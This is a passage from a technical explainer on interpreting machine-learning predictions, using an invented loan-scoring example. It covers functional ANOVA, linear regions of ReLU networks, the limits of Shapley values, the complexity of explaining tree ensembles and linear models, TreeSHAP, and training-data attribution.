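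A tree's depth limits how many inputs can interact. Each leaf of a depth-six tree depends on at most six conditions, so a sum of such trees has no term with more than six inputs. That still allows 848 of the 1,024 terms, compared with 56 for trees of depth two and 11 for one-split trees. But the limit applies only to the sum. If the model then converts the sum into a probability or a yes-or-no vote, interactions of any size can appear, because one input's effect now depends on all the others, as in logistic regression.

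When inputs are independent, the variance of the predictions is the sum of the variances of the terms. This does not hold for correlated inputs, because the terms overlap (*InstaSHAP*, 2025). *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gave an explicit form of the decomposition for correlated categorical inputs, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) later did the same for continuous ones. The theorem for continuous inputs requires every combination of values to have some minimum probability density. The wage data don't meet this condition, since nobody aged 25 has 40 years of experience.

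Ferrere and colleagues also estimated the terms for boosted trees and neural networks trained on six data sets. Main effects and pairwise terms together reproduced between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance of the predictions, and for five of the twelve models main effects alone reproduced 86 to 94 per cent. Some of the shortfall is estimation error, since on one data set the method recovered only 94 per cent of the variance of a model that had no interactions.

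These models are therefore much closer to a short list of curves and pairs than the count of 1,024 terms suggests. The terms left out can still change an individual decision. If loan scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, omitting 10 per cent of the variance would give a typical error of about 16 points, which is more than the seven points by which the applicant in the table passed.

Other models seem to rely more on interactions among many inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, found terms that combine very many inputs in a random forest that predicted income. They averaged the number of inputs per term, weighting each term by its absolute size, so many small terms that partly cancel can raise the average without adding much variance. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, also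 had such terms, yet showing someone those cases explains its prediction quite well.

### Linear regions

The loan network reduces to one linear formula for all applicants who activate the same neurons, and the formula's coefficients can be read like those in the loan table. The part of the input space where such a formula holds is called a linear region.

The coefficients change at the boundary where a neuron switches on or off. Suppose the neuron max(0, 2 × income − 0.1 × credit use − 3), with monthly income in thousands and credit use in per cent, adds four times its output to the score, and income has no other effect. At 50 per cent credit use, each extra 1,000 of income adds 8 points above 4,000 and nothing below it. If an applicant's income fell from 5,000 to 2,000, applying the coefficient of 8 throughout would give a loss of 24 points, but the actual loss would be 8.

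Each hidden neuron is either on or off, so a network with 128 of them has at most 2¹²⁸ regions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved a lower bound on the maximum number of regions that grows exponentially with depth. For the 10-64-64-1 loan network, their formula gives a bound of about 10¹⁹.

Networks with that many regions need finely tuned weights. One construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons can make 1,024 teeth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports that adding a little random noise to the weights of such a network removed most of the teeth. Hanin and Rolnick also proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number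 of neurons. In their experiments, the number of regions along a line about equalled the number of neurons before training, and the two stayed within a small factor of each other as the networks learned to recognise handwritten digits.

Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to whole volumes of input space in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). With p inputs and N neurons, the typical number of regions is roughly Nᵖ/p!, whatever the depth. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608. They trained such networks to memorise random labels, a task for which having many regions ought to help, but the number rose by no more than a small factor. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports a similar gap in networks with four layers of 128 neurons, which had an estimated 7,060 regions against an upper bound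 of 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

Even "surprisingly few" regions can be a large number. For the loan network, Nᵖ/p! is about 3 × 10¹⁴, or some two billion regions for each of the 150,000 borrowers. Unless the borrowers cluster in a small number of regions, most of them could have their own coefficients. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the experiments counted regions only along lines and planes. Along a line there are far fewer regions, so a graph of one applicant's score against income, with everything else fixed, should have at most a hundred or so straight pieces and be easy to read.

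### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is the best-known attribution score. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The calculation fixes the inputs one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

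φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out input i. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. There are 2ᵖ sets of inputs in all, so the computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly with the number of inputs, p.

The Shapley value is attractive because it has four properties. Its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Two inputs with the same effect on every v(S) get the same score, and an input that never changes v(S) gets zero. When two models are added together, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two models. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all four properties.

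In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average income is 6,000, income scores 6 × (5 − 6) = −6 in the original loan model, although its row in the table shows +30. The numbers differ because the Shapley value compares the applicant with the average borrower rather than with someone who has no income, as the table does.

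With interactions, the Shapley value gives each input its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Bordt and von Luxburg write this as

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

In the product example, income gets 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 points and credit use gets −3 + 0.25 = −2.75. The equal split follows from the symmetry property. Someone who sees only the two scores cannot tell that there was an interaction.

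The exclusive-or function shows how much one score per input can leave out. Its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output is 0.5. At (1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁ first leaves the expected output at 0.5, because x₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and fixing x₂ then lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, fixing x₁ causes the whole drop. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25. At (1, 0) the output is 1, and the same calculation gives each input a score of +0.25.

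So x₁ = 1 scores −0.25 in one case and +0.25 in the other. Each score applies only to its own case, so it cannot serve as a coefficient for x₁. Both main effects are zero, and the single pair term, which is −0.5 or +0.5, accounts for all the variation.

The scores still have some merit here because they treat the two inputs equally. By contrast, *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) reports that, for boosted trees trained on exclusive-or data, the software's built-in importance measure assigned all the importance to one input, even though neither input is useful without the other.

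### Different models with the same scores

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if an input changed. The table below shows three invented models with two fair binary inputs. All three average 0.5 and output 0 at (1, 1), where each input gets a score of −0.25.

| Case (x₁, x₂) | Exclusive-or | Additive model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
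| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 raises the output by 1 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second, but lowers it by 1 in the third. The scores at (1, 1) are not enough to tell which model produced them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for any method that is complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data. When a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, a linear method scores each input as if its function were the whole model. SHAP, popular software for estimating Shapley values, meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which averages a network's slope along a straight path from a baseline case to the actual one.

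The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside the small range of interest. Second, the class of models must be able to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this, but linear models cannot.

Under these assumptions, for any two ways the model might respond to an input near the case, such as rising and falling, no rule that uses only the scores can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. In medical testing terms, the rule's sensitivity plus specificity can't be guaranteed to exceed 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

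The proof changes the model away from the input being explained. Suppose a model uses only income and gives the applicant 557 points. Income's Shapley value is then 557 minus the average score, which is +57 if the average is 500 and −43 if it is 600. The lender could move the average from 500 to 600 by changing the scores of people who earn more than 10,000 a month, without affecting how the score responds to income near 5,000. In this way, a model can combine any local behaviour with any attribution score.

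This is a worst-case result because it covers every model in the class, including ones that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, they proved that the score's sign differs from the slope's between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used the scores to guess whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods based on local slopes did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but all the methods did badly on images.

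Attribution scores still correctly divide the gap between a given prediction and the average one, which is what they were built to do. The effect of a very small change in one input is given by the model's slope, and the effect of a larger change can be found by running the model again. For example, finding out how another 500 of monthly income would affect a refused applicant's result takes one extra prediction.

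Checking every possible change takes more evaluations of the model. For models whose output changes no faster than their inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changes of up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Their formula implies that detecting this over 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms, takes five evaluations for a single input and about 20,000 for ten inputs that can change together.

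Another criticism is that Shapley values can misidentify which inputs matter. Suppose a model returns x₁ when a switch is 0 and x₂ when the switch is 1. The three inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the prediction being explained is the one where all three are 1. The switch has a Shapley value of zero, yet fixing x₂ and the switch guarantees the prediction, while fixing x₂ alone does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines an input as relevant if it belongs to some set of inputs that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any input were removed. It proves that, for every even number of inputs from four up, there is a function for which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. Calling this a refutation seems too strong, because Shapley values measure changes in the average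 prediction, not whether a set of inputs guarantees it. But the proof does show that it is a mistake to read a zero as "irrelevant" in this sense.

### Correlated inputs

The definition of v(S) left open how the inputs outside S should vary. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the fixed values of the inputs in S. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but can differ greatly otherwise.

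Interventional scores can depend on the model's output for people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that, in census data, the calculation can combine "never married" with "husband". The model was not trained on any such case, so its output there may be meaningless, but it is still included in the average.

Conditional scores avoid impossible combinations of inputs but give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose a wage model uses only experience, which has a correlation of 0.9 with age. For someone two standard deviations above average on both, with the prediction measured in the same units, the interventional scores are 2 for experience and 0 for age. In the conditional version, knowing the person's age raises their expected experience to 1.8, so age gets half of that, 0.9, and experience gets 1.1. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley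 Values* (2023) found the same problem in simulations, where the conditional score of an unused input changed with its correlation with the input that the model used.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends interventional scores for explaining the model and conditional scores for studying relationships in the data. Interventional scores are clearly better for debugging because, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes, they can show whether a model uses weight or body mass index. A regulator looking for discrimination may want conditional scores, because if a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcode as a stand-in, ethnicity gets an interventional score of zero. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, list hidden dependence on sensitive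 attributes among the drawbacks of scoring unrealistic cases. Causal knowledge could help settle how correlated inputs should share credit, but people often lack it.

Correlation also limits rankings of inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers two correlated inputs that are interchangeable in the data, so one training run may rely more on the first and another on the second. The paper proves that no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across runs and complete, meaning free of ties. A faithful ranking without ties puts the first input on top for one model and the second on top for the other, so it isn't stable. The proof checker Lean has verified this core result, but the paper's numerical estimates of how unequal the scores become rest on further assumptions about training. Averaging the scores over many models gives a stable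 ranking, but the two inputs then tie.

Completeness and linearity can coexist, since Shapley values have both properties. Caraker and colleagues therefore misread Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem when they describe it as a proof that the two are incompatible.

### When interactions are few

The negative results matter much less when a model has few interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a sum of one curve per input, each input's interventional Shapley value equals the height of its curve, up to a constant, even when the inputs are correlated. For the 500 one-split trees, one could recover the model's ten curves by computing the scores for many applicants and plotting each input's scores against its values. This is consistent with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because knowing that a model is additive is the kind of extra information people need under that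 theorem. They also need to see the whole curve, since a single score gives only its height at one point.

The same idea extends to models with interactions if the explanation scores the interactions separately. For exclusive-or at (1, 1), an explanation with pair scores gives 0 to each input and −0.5 to the pair, showing that the inputs act together. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute such scores. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) requires the scores to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, while *Faith-Shap* (2022) uses the scores that best approximate the model's behaviour over all sets of inputs. The methods differ in how they treat interactions that involve too many inputs to get their own score. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the methods all give the same answer when there are no such interactions, at least in the interventional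 version.

Explanations that also score groups of inputs are more accurate, but they soon become hard to read. With ten inputs, adding pairs increases the number of scores from 10 to 55, and adding triples brings it to 175. *shapiq* (2024) found that pair scores consistently described models better than single scores, but that large interactions needed scores for similarly large groups of inputs. Large interactions are also hard to estimate. In a test with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one.

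One way to explain a prediction is to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it when the others change by a limited amount. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that finding this set can be as hard as in an unrestricted network, even if no interaction involves more than some fixed number of inputs. This is because interactions can overlap. If income interacts with credit use, credit use with age, and age with late payments, each interaction involves only two inputs, but all four are linked. The problem becomes much easier when the interacting inputs fall into small separate groups.

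Keeping the groups separate may reduce accuracy only a little. On data about home-equity credit lines, Refaeli and colleagues got 74.1 per cent of test cases right with separate groups and 72.5 per cent with every pair allowed. In the model with separate groups, fixing about a fifth of the inputs was enough, on average, to guarantee that small changes in all the others would not change the prediction. On California house prices, though, the model with every pair did slightly better, and on bicycle rentals accuracy kept rising as larger groups allowed three-way and four-way interactions.

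## Proofs about how much computation an explanation needs

The smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction can be easy to find in one kind of model and practically impossible to find in another. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses such differences to measure interpretability: one class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question about predictions, if answering that question takes fundamentally less computation.

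### Questions a refused applicant might ask

Suppose a lender uses the invented loan tree and refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 10 per cent or more. It then refuses everyone who has ever been 90 days late, and anyone else who uses more than 60 per cent of their credit and earns less than 4,000 a month. It would therefore refuse an applicant who has never been 90 days late but uses 70 per cent of their credit and earns 3,000 a month. That applicant could ask five questions about the decision.

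| Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the refusal? | Credit use and income together do, whatever the payment record; credit use alone does not |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Credit use and income |
| What is the smallest number of inputs whose change would reverse it? | One, either income or credit use |
| If some inputs stay fixed, what share of possible applicants still get a refusal? | With only credit use fixed, three of the four combinations of income and payment record |
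| What are the Shapley values? | +0.29 each for credit use and income, −0.21 for the payment record |

The last two answers treat the three conditions in the tree as yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to hold. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision.

Three yes-or-no inputs give only eight kinds of applicant, which can all be listed, but 60 inputs give about 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need 36 years, so it matters whether there is a faster method than checking them all.

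Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For problems in NP, a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". If someone claims that changing two particular inputs would reverse a refusal, running the model once is enough to check the claim, but finding those two inputs may take far longer. Problems in coNP have quick checks for a "no" instead. If the question is whether an applicant's credit use and income guarantee refusal, a single approved applicant with the same values proves that they don't.

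The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The hardness results below depend on the assumption that none exists. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to find how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one.

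### Single models and votes

For a linear model with yes-or-no inputs, the smallest change is easy to find. A program ranks the inputs by how far changing each one could move the score towards the cutoff, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. A similar ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. For a tree, the program works upwards from the leaves, recording at each split the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite decision.

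But Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a single tree, and that the counting question is #P-complete for a linear model. Trees are therefore harder to explain than linear models on the first question and easier on the second. All four questions in the study are harder for neural networks than for trees, and all but counting are harder for neural networks than for linear models.

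Counting is hard for linear models when their coefficients have many digits. The points on a scorecard are small whole numbers, so a program can go through the inputs one at a time and tabulate how many combinations reach each total. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) showed that a similar method works for Shapley values.

Their main subject is what happens when several models vote. The table combines their results with earlier ones. Its entries for Shapley values apply when the inputs are independent and the model's output is a yes-or-no decision.

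| Question | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set suffice? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
| Share that keep the decision | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

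A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. The class Σ₂ is one level above NP. For an ensemble of trees that vote, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is hard, because it requires ruling out every possible exception. Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires searching through many candidates.

The four questions that Barceló and colleagues studied are in the same complexity classes for a forest of voting trees as for a neural network. This supports the common view that a forest is a black box even though each of its trees is readable. Letting several neural networks vote doesn't put the questions in a harder class, because placing the networks side by side and adding a final layer that counts the votes makes one larger network.

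The classes in the table are too coarse to separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale and some further assumptions to prove that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in those with six.

### How a vote of small trees encodes a logic puzzle

Voting makes such a difference because a few simple trees can together express any list of rules. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives the construction. Suppose a lender has three rules, each with three conditions, and refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Each rule gets a tree that votes to refuse when the rule applies, and two more trees always vote to refuse. If any rule applies, at least three of the five trees vote to refuse, and if none applies, only two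 do, so the majority vote always matches the lender's rules. The construction uses 2n − 1 trees for n rules.

When this forest refuses an applicant, the refusal doesn't depend on their inputs at all if the rules together cover every possible applicant. Deciding whether a long list of rules covers every case is a classic coNP-complete problem, even when each rule has only three conditions. Each tree in this forest has only three splits and four leaves and is easy to understand on its own, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

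The smallest change that would reverse a decision is hard to find with even smaller trees, which need only two splits each. Suppose each tree is a rule that rejects anyone who lacks both of two documents, such as a payslip and a tax return. An applicant with no documents wants to know the fewest that would get them past every rule. This is the vertex cover problem, which means finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link, and it is NP-complete.

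Bassan and colleagues conclude that shrinking the trees to a constant size does not make an ensemble any easier to interpret, which is too broad if it includes trees with a single split. When the inputs are yes-or-no, a vote of one-split trees is a linear model, because each tree adds a fixed amount that depends on one input. Ranking the inputs by their effect on the vote then gives the smallest change that flips the prediction and the smallest sufficient reason. The same reasoning works for the 500 one-split trees that reduce to ten curves, since a program can look up the highest and lowest point of each curve. Explanations become hard to compute once a tree can combine two conditions, which also allows inputs to interact.

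### Two linear models, or three trees

Reducing the number of models helps with trees but not with linear models. Suppose four yes-or-no inputs are worth 14, 23, 31 and 46 points. One linear model approves anyone with a total of 59 or less, the other approves anyone with 61 or more, and a person is approved if the two models disagree. Together they refuse only people with exactly 60 points, such as someone who has the inputs worth 14 and 46. To check whether every possible person is approved, one has to check whether any subset of the numbers adds up to exactly 60. This is easy with four numbers, but in general it is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

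So checking a sufficient reason is hard with just two linear models, and a variant of the same proof covers the smallest change. Bassan and colleagues claim in their introduction that two models are enough for every question, but their proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five. Counting is already hard for one linear model, and so is computing Shapley values.

These proofs also need numbers with many digits. If the points are small whole numbers, the two models can reach few enough pairs of totals for a program to list them all. Two ordinary scorecards that vote would therefore not be hard to explain in this sense, so the result is less alarming for lenders than it sounds.

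With trees, a program can answer four of the five questions in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed. Every applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, and that combination of leaves determines the vote. The program can go through all the combinations, discard the impossible ones, and check whether any of the rest gives the opposite decision. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

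However, the number of trees is in the exponent of the running time. The deep loan forest has 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations, so a method that takes polynomial time for a fixed number of trees is still impractical there. A much better method probably doesn't exist, because Bassan and colleagues proved that these questions are at least as hard as finding a group of k people who all know one another, and every known method for that has k in the exponent of its running time.

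The exception among the five questions is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree. But with a fixed number of trees, a program can find in polynomial time a sufficient reason from which no input can be removed, though a smaller one might exist.

Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This would work for three trees, but forests usually need many more to be accurate. Izza and Marques-Silva tried 30 to 200 trees and got the best accuracy with 100. The advice is also wrong for one-split trees, which are the shallowest and the easiest to read.

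### Why TreeSHAP is fast anyway

According to the table, Shapley values are #P-hard for a vote of trees, yet the widely used TreeSHAP algorithm computes them exactly and quickly for forests and boosted trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it. Instead of working through every set of inputs separately, as the direct method does, TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together. At a split on income, the sets that include income follow the applicant's branch, while the others divide between both branches in proportion to the training cases that went each way. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each size of set because the Shapley formula gives sets of different sizes different weights.

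According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the direct method takes time proportional to T·L·M·2ᴹ and TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, M the number of inputs and D the depth. For the deep loan forest, the direct method needs about 330 million steps and TreeSHAP about 1.2 million. If the lender collected 50 inputs instead of ten, the direct method would need around 2 × 10²¹ steps, while TreeSHAP would still need 1.2 million. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one factor of D, which reduces the 1.2 million steps to about 190,000.

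All these algorithms compute Shapley values for one tree at a time and add up the results. This works because the Shapley values for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's Shapley values. If the forest's output is the average of its trees' predictions, each tree's contribution to the Shapley values doesn't depend on what the other trees predict.

A vote removes this independence. Suppose three trees each output one yes-or-no input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the forest averages the trees, the first input has a Shapley value of 1/6 whenever it equals 1, whatever the other inputs are. If the forest reports the majority, the first input's value is 1/6 when all three inputs are 1, but 1/3 when only the third is 0, because the first tree's vote then matters more. One can't work out the first tree's contribution without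 looking at the others.

Shapley values are also directly linked to counting. When the output is a yes-or-no decision, its average over all possible applicants is the share who get a "yes". The Shapley values add up to the decision minus that average, so anyone who could compute them quickly could find the share by subtraction and solve a #P-hard counting problem. This difficulty doesn't arise for a sum of trees, because its average is the sum of the trees' averages, which are easy to compute.

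*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the contrast holds quite generally. Interventional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the output is a sum of trees, even for some kinds of dependent inputs. They are hard to compute when the trees decide by vote, even in the simplest version, which compares the applicant with a single reference case. Conditional Shapley values, which take account of correlations between inputs, are NP-hard to compute even for a single tree if the input distribution comes from a data set.

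This last result limits what TreeSHAP can compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two TreeSHAP settings, an interventional one that uses a reference data set and a path-dependent one that uses the proportions of training cases at each split. Unless P equals NP, the path-dependent setting can't always give the exact conditional values it appears to give. It does compute exactly a quantity defined by the tree's own branches.

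A lender can quickly compute exact scores for the risk predicted by a forest that averages its trees. For boosted trees, the scores apply to the log-odds, because the probability is not a sum of the trees' outputs.

### Forests that solvers can explain

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works for every possible forest, including forests constructed to encode logic problems, but it doesn't rule out a method that is fast on forests produced by training. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that it is hard even to check whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason from which no input can be removed, but they found such reasons for real forests, usually in under a second.

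They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes every path through every tree and requires the majority vote to differ from the actual prediction. The solver doesn't need the exact values of numerical inputs, only which of the forest's cut-offs they lie between. If it finds no case where the fixed inputs stay the same and the prediction changes, those inputs are a sufficient reason.

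Their small example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease from blocked arteries, good circulation, chest pain and weight. The patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70, and two of the three trees vote for heart disease. The method starts with all four inputs fixed and tries to release them one at a time. Circulation and weight can vary freely without changing the prediction, but releasing either blocked arteries or chest pain could change it, so those two inputs together are a sufficient reason. With n inputs, the search takes about n calls to the solver.

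Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on 32 public data sets with 4 to 64 inputs, using forests of 100 trees between three and eight levels deep. On an ordinary laptop, explanations took under a second on average for all but three data sets. The largest forest whose results they list, which recognises the 26 letters of the alphabet, has about 44,000 splits and leaves, and explaining one prediction took 1.6 seconds on average and 6.9 seconds at most. The deep loan forest isn't much larger, with 63,500, and it has only two possible outcomes, whereas the slowest cases in the tests had many. On average the solver was about 14 times faster than Anchor, a popular method that gives no guarantee.

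Bassan and colleagues list later work that applies optimisation solvers and more expressive logic solvers to tree ensembles, and *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) represents forests as circuits. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms that produce some kinds of explanation for any network or ensemble that makes predictions in polynomial time. These results don't contradict the hardness proofs, but they mean that "hard to explain" in the table is a poor guide to how long a lender would wait for an explanation.

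Approximate answers are often easier still. Running the model on 10,000 random cases is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of applicants would keep the same decision. But sampling can't establish that a set of inputs is a sufficient reason, because a single exception among a billion cases would refute that, and a random sample would almost certainly miss the exception.

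An explanation that takes a second to compute may still be too long to use. Judging by the number of solver calls Izza and Marques-Silva report, their sufficient reasons contained about 2 of 21 inputs on a thyroid data set but about 35 of 64 on one called karhunen. Together, those 35 values guarantee the result, but few people would find such a long list enlightening. Sufficient reasons may be this long partly because they have to hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including combinations that no real person could have.

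Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't present theirs, which is based on computation, as the right one. How hard an explanation is to compute doesn't always match how hard it is for a person. A computer can rank the inputs of a linear model with 10,000 inputs almost instantly, but the smallest sufficient reason might contain thousands of them, too many for a person to take in. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a decision tree is NP-complete in general, but anyone can find it in the four-leaf loan tree by looking.

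## Formulas that trace a prediction to its training examples

Attribution scores and sufficient reasons relate a prediction to the applicant's inputs and take the trained model as given. Training-data attribution relates a prediction to the past borrowers whose records trained the model. It might show, for example, that a refusal depends heavily on one mislabelled record. For linear regression and some tree ensembles, an exact formula gives each past outcome a weight in the prediction. For neural networks, the formulas are either approximate or need a record of the whole training run.

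### Linear regression and leverage

Suppose a lender fits a straight line to data on five past borrowers to predict loan size from monthly income, both in thousands. The best line is loan = 3.04 + 0.74 × income, which predicts 6.74 for a new applicant who earns 5. The table shows how that prediction depends on each borrower.

| Borrower | Income | Loan | Leverage | Weight in the prediction | Change if removed |
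|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.14 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.18 | +0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | +1.76 |

Multiplying each loan by its weight and adding up gives 6.74 again. With one input, borrower i's weight is

wᵢ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where n is the number of borrowers, x₀ the applicant's income and x̄ the borrowers' average income. The weights depend on the incomes but not on the loans. They can be negative. For an applicant who earns 1, borrower 5 has a weight of −0.16, because a larger loan to borrower 5 would tilt the line and lower its left end.

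Leverage is the weight that a borrower's own outcome has in the model's prediction for that borrower. Borrower 5 earns far more than the others and has a leverage of 0.92, so the line has to pass close to that loan whatever its size. Leverage also gives the exact leave-one-out effect, the change in a prediction when the lender removes one borrower and fits the line again:

change = −wᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

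Here hᵢ is the leverage and eᵢ is the actual loan minus the predicted one. Borrower 5's loan is only 0.44 below the line, and 0.32 × 0.44 is 0.14. Dividing by 1 − 0.92 gives 1.76, which matches the rise in the prediction from 6.74 to 8.50 when the line is fitted to only the other four borrowers.

A past borrower can have a large weight but no leave-one-out effect. The weight is how much the prediction would rise if that borrower's loan had been one unit larger. If the loan lies exactly on the fitted line, removing the borrower doesn't change the prediction.

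The same formulas work with many inputs. A linear regression trained on 150,000 borrowers gives each borrower a weight in every prediction, but people can follow the prediction without those weights because the coefficients contain everything the model learned from the data. Dependence on many training examples therefore isn't enough to make a model a black box.

### Random forests

If the applicant's leaf in a tree holds four borrowers, the tree predicts their average outcome, so each has a weight of 1/4 and everyone else has zero. A forest that averages its trees also averages their weights:

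wᵢ(x) = (1/T) · Σ [i shares a leaf with x in tree t] / (size of that leaf)

The sum runs over the T trees. The table gives an example with three invented trees and six borrowers, where an outcome of 1 means default and 0 means repayment.

| Borrower | Outcome | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/12 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/12 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/12 |
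| D | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/12 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and E defaulted, so the predicted risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. B and C each share two leaves with the applicant, but B has more weight because one of the leaves it shares is small. *Random forests and adaptive nearest neighbors* (Lin and Jeon, 2006) describes forests as a method that predicts from nearby past cases and learns from the data what counts as near.

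This explanation seems usable, since a loan officer could pull the files of A and B. It would work less well in the deep loan forest. If each tree divides 150,000 borrowers evenly among 64 leaves, about 2,344 of them share the applicant's leaf in any one tree. Even a borrower who shares the applicant's leaf in all 500 trees then has a weight of only about 0.0004.

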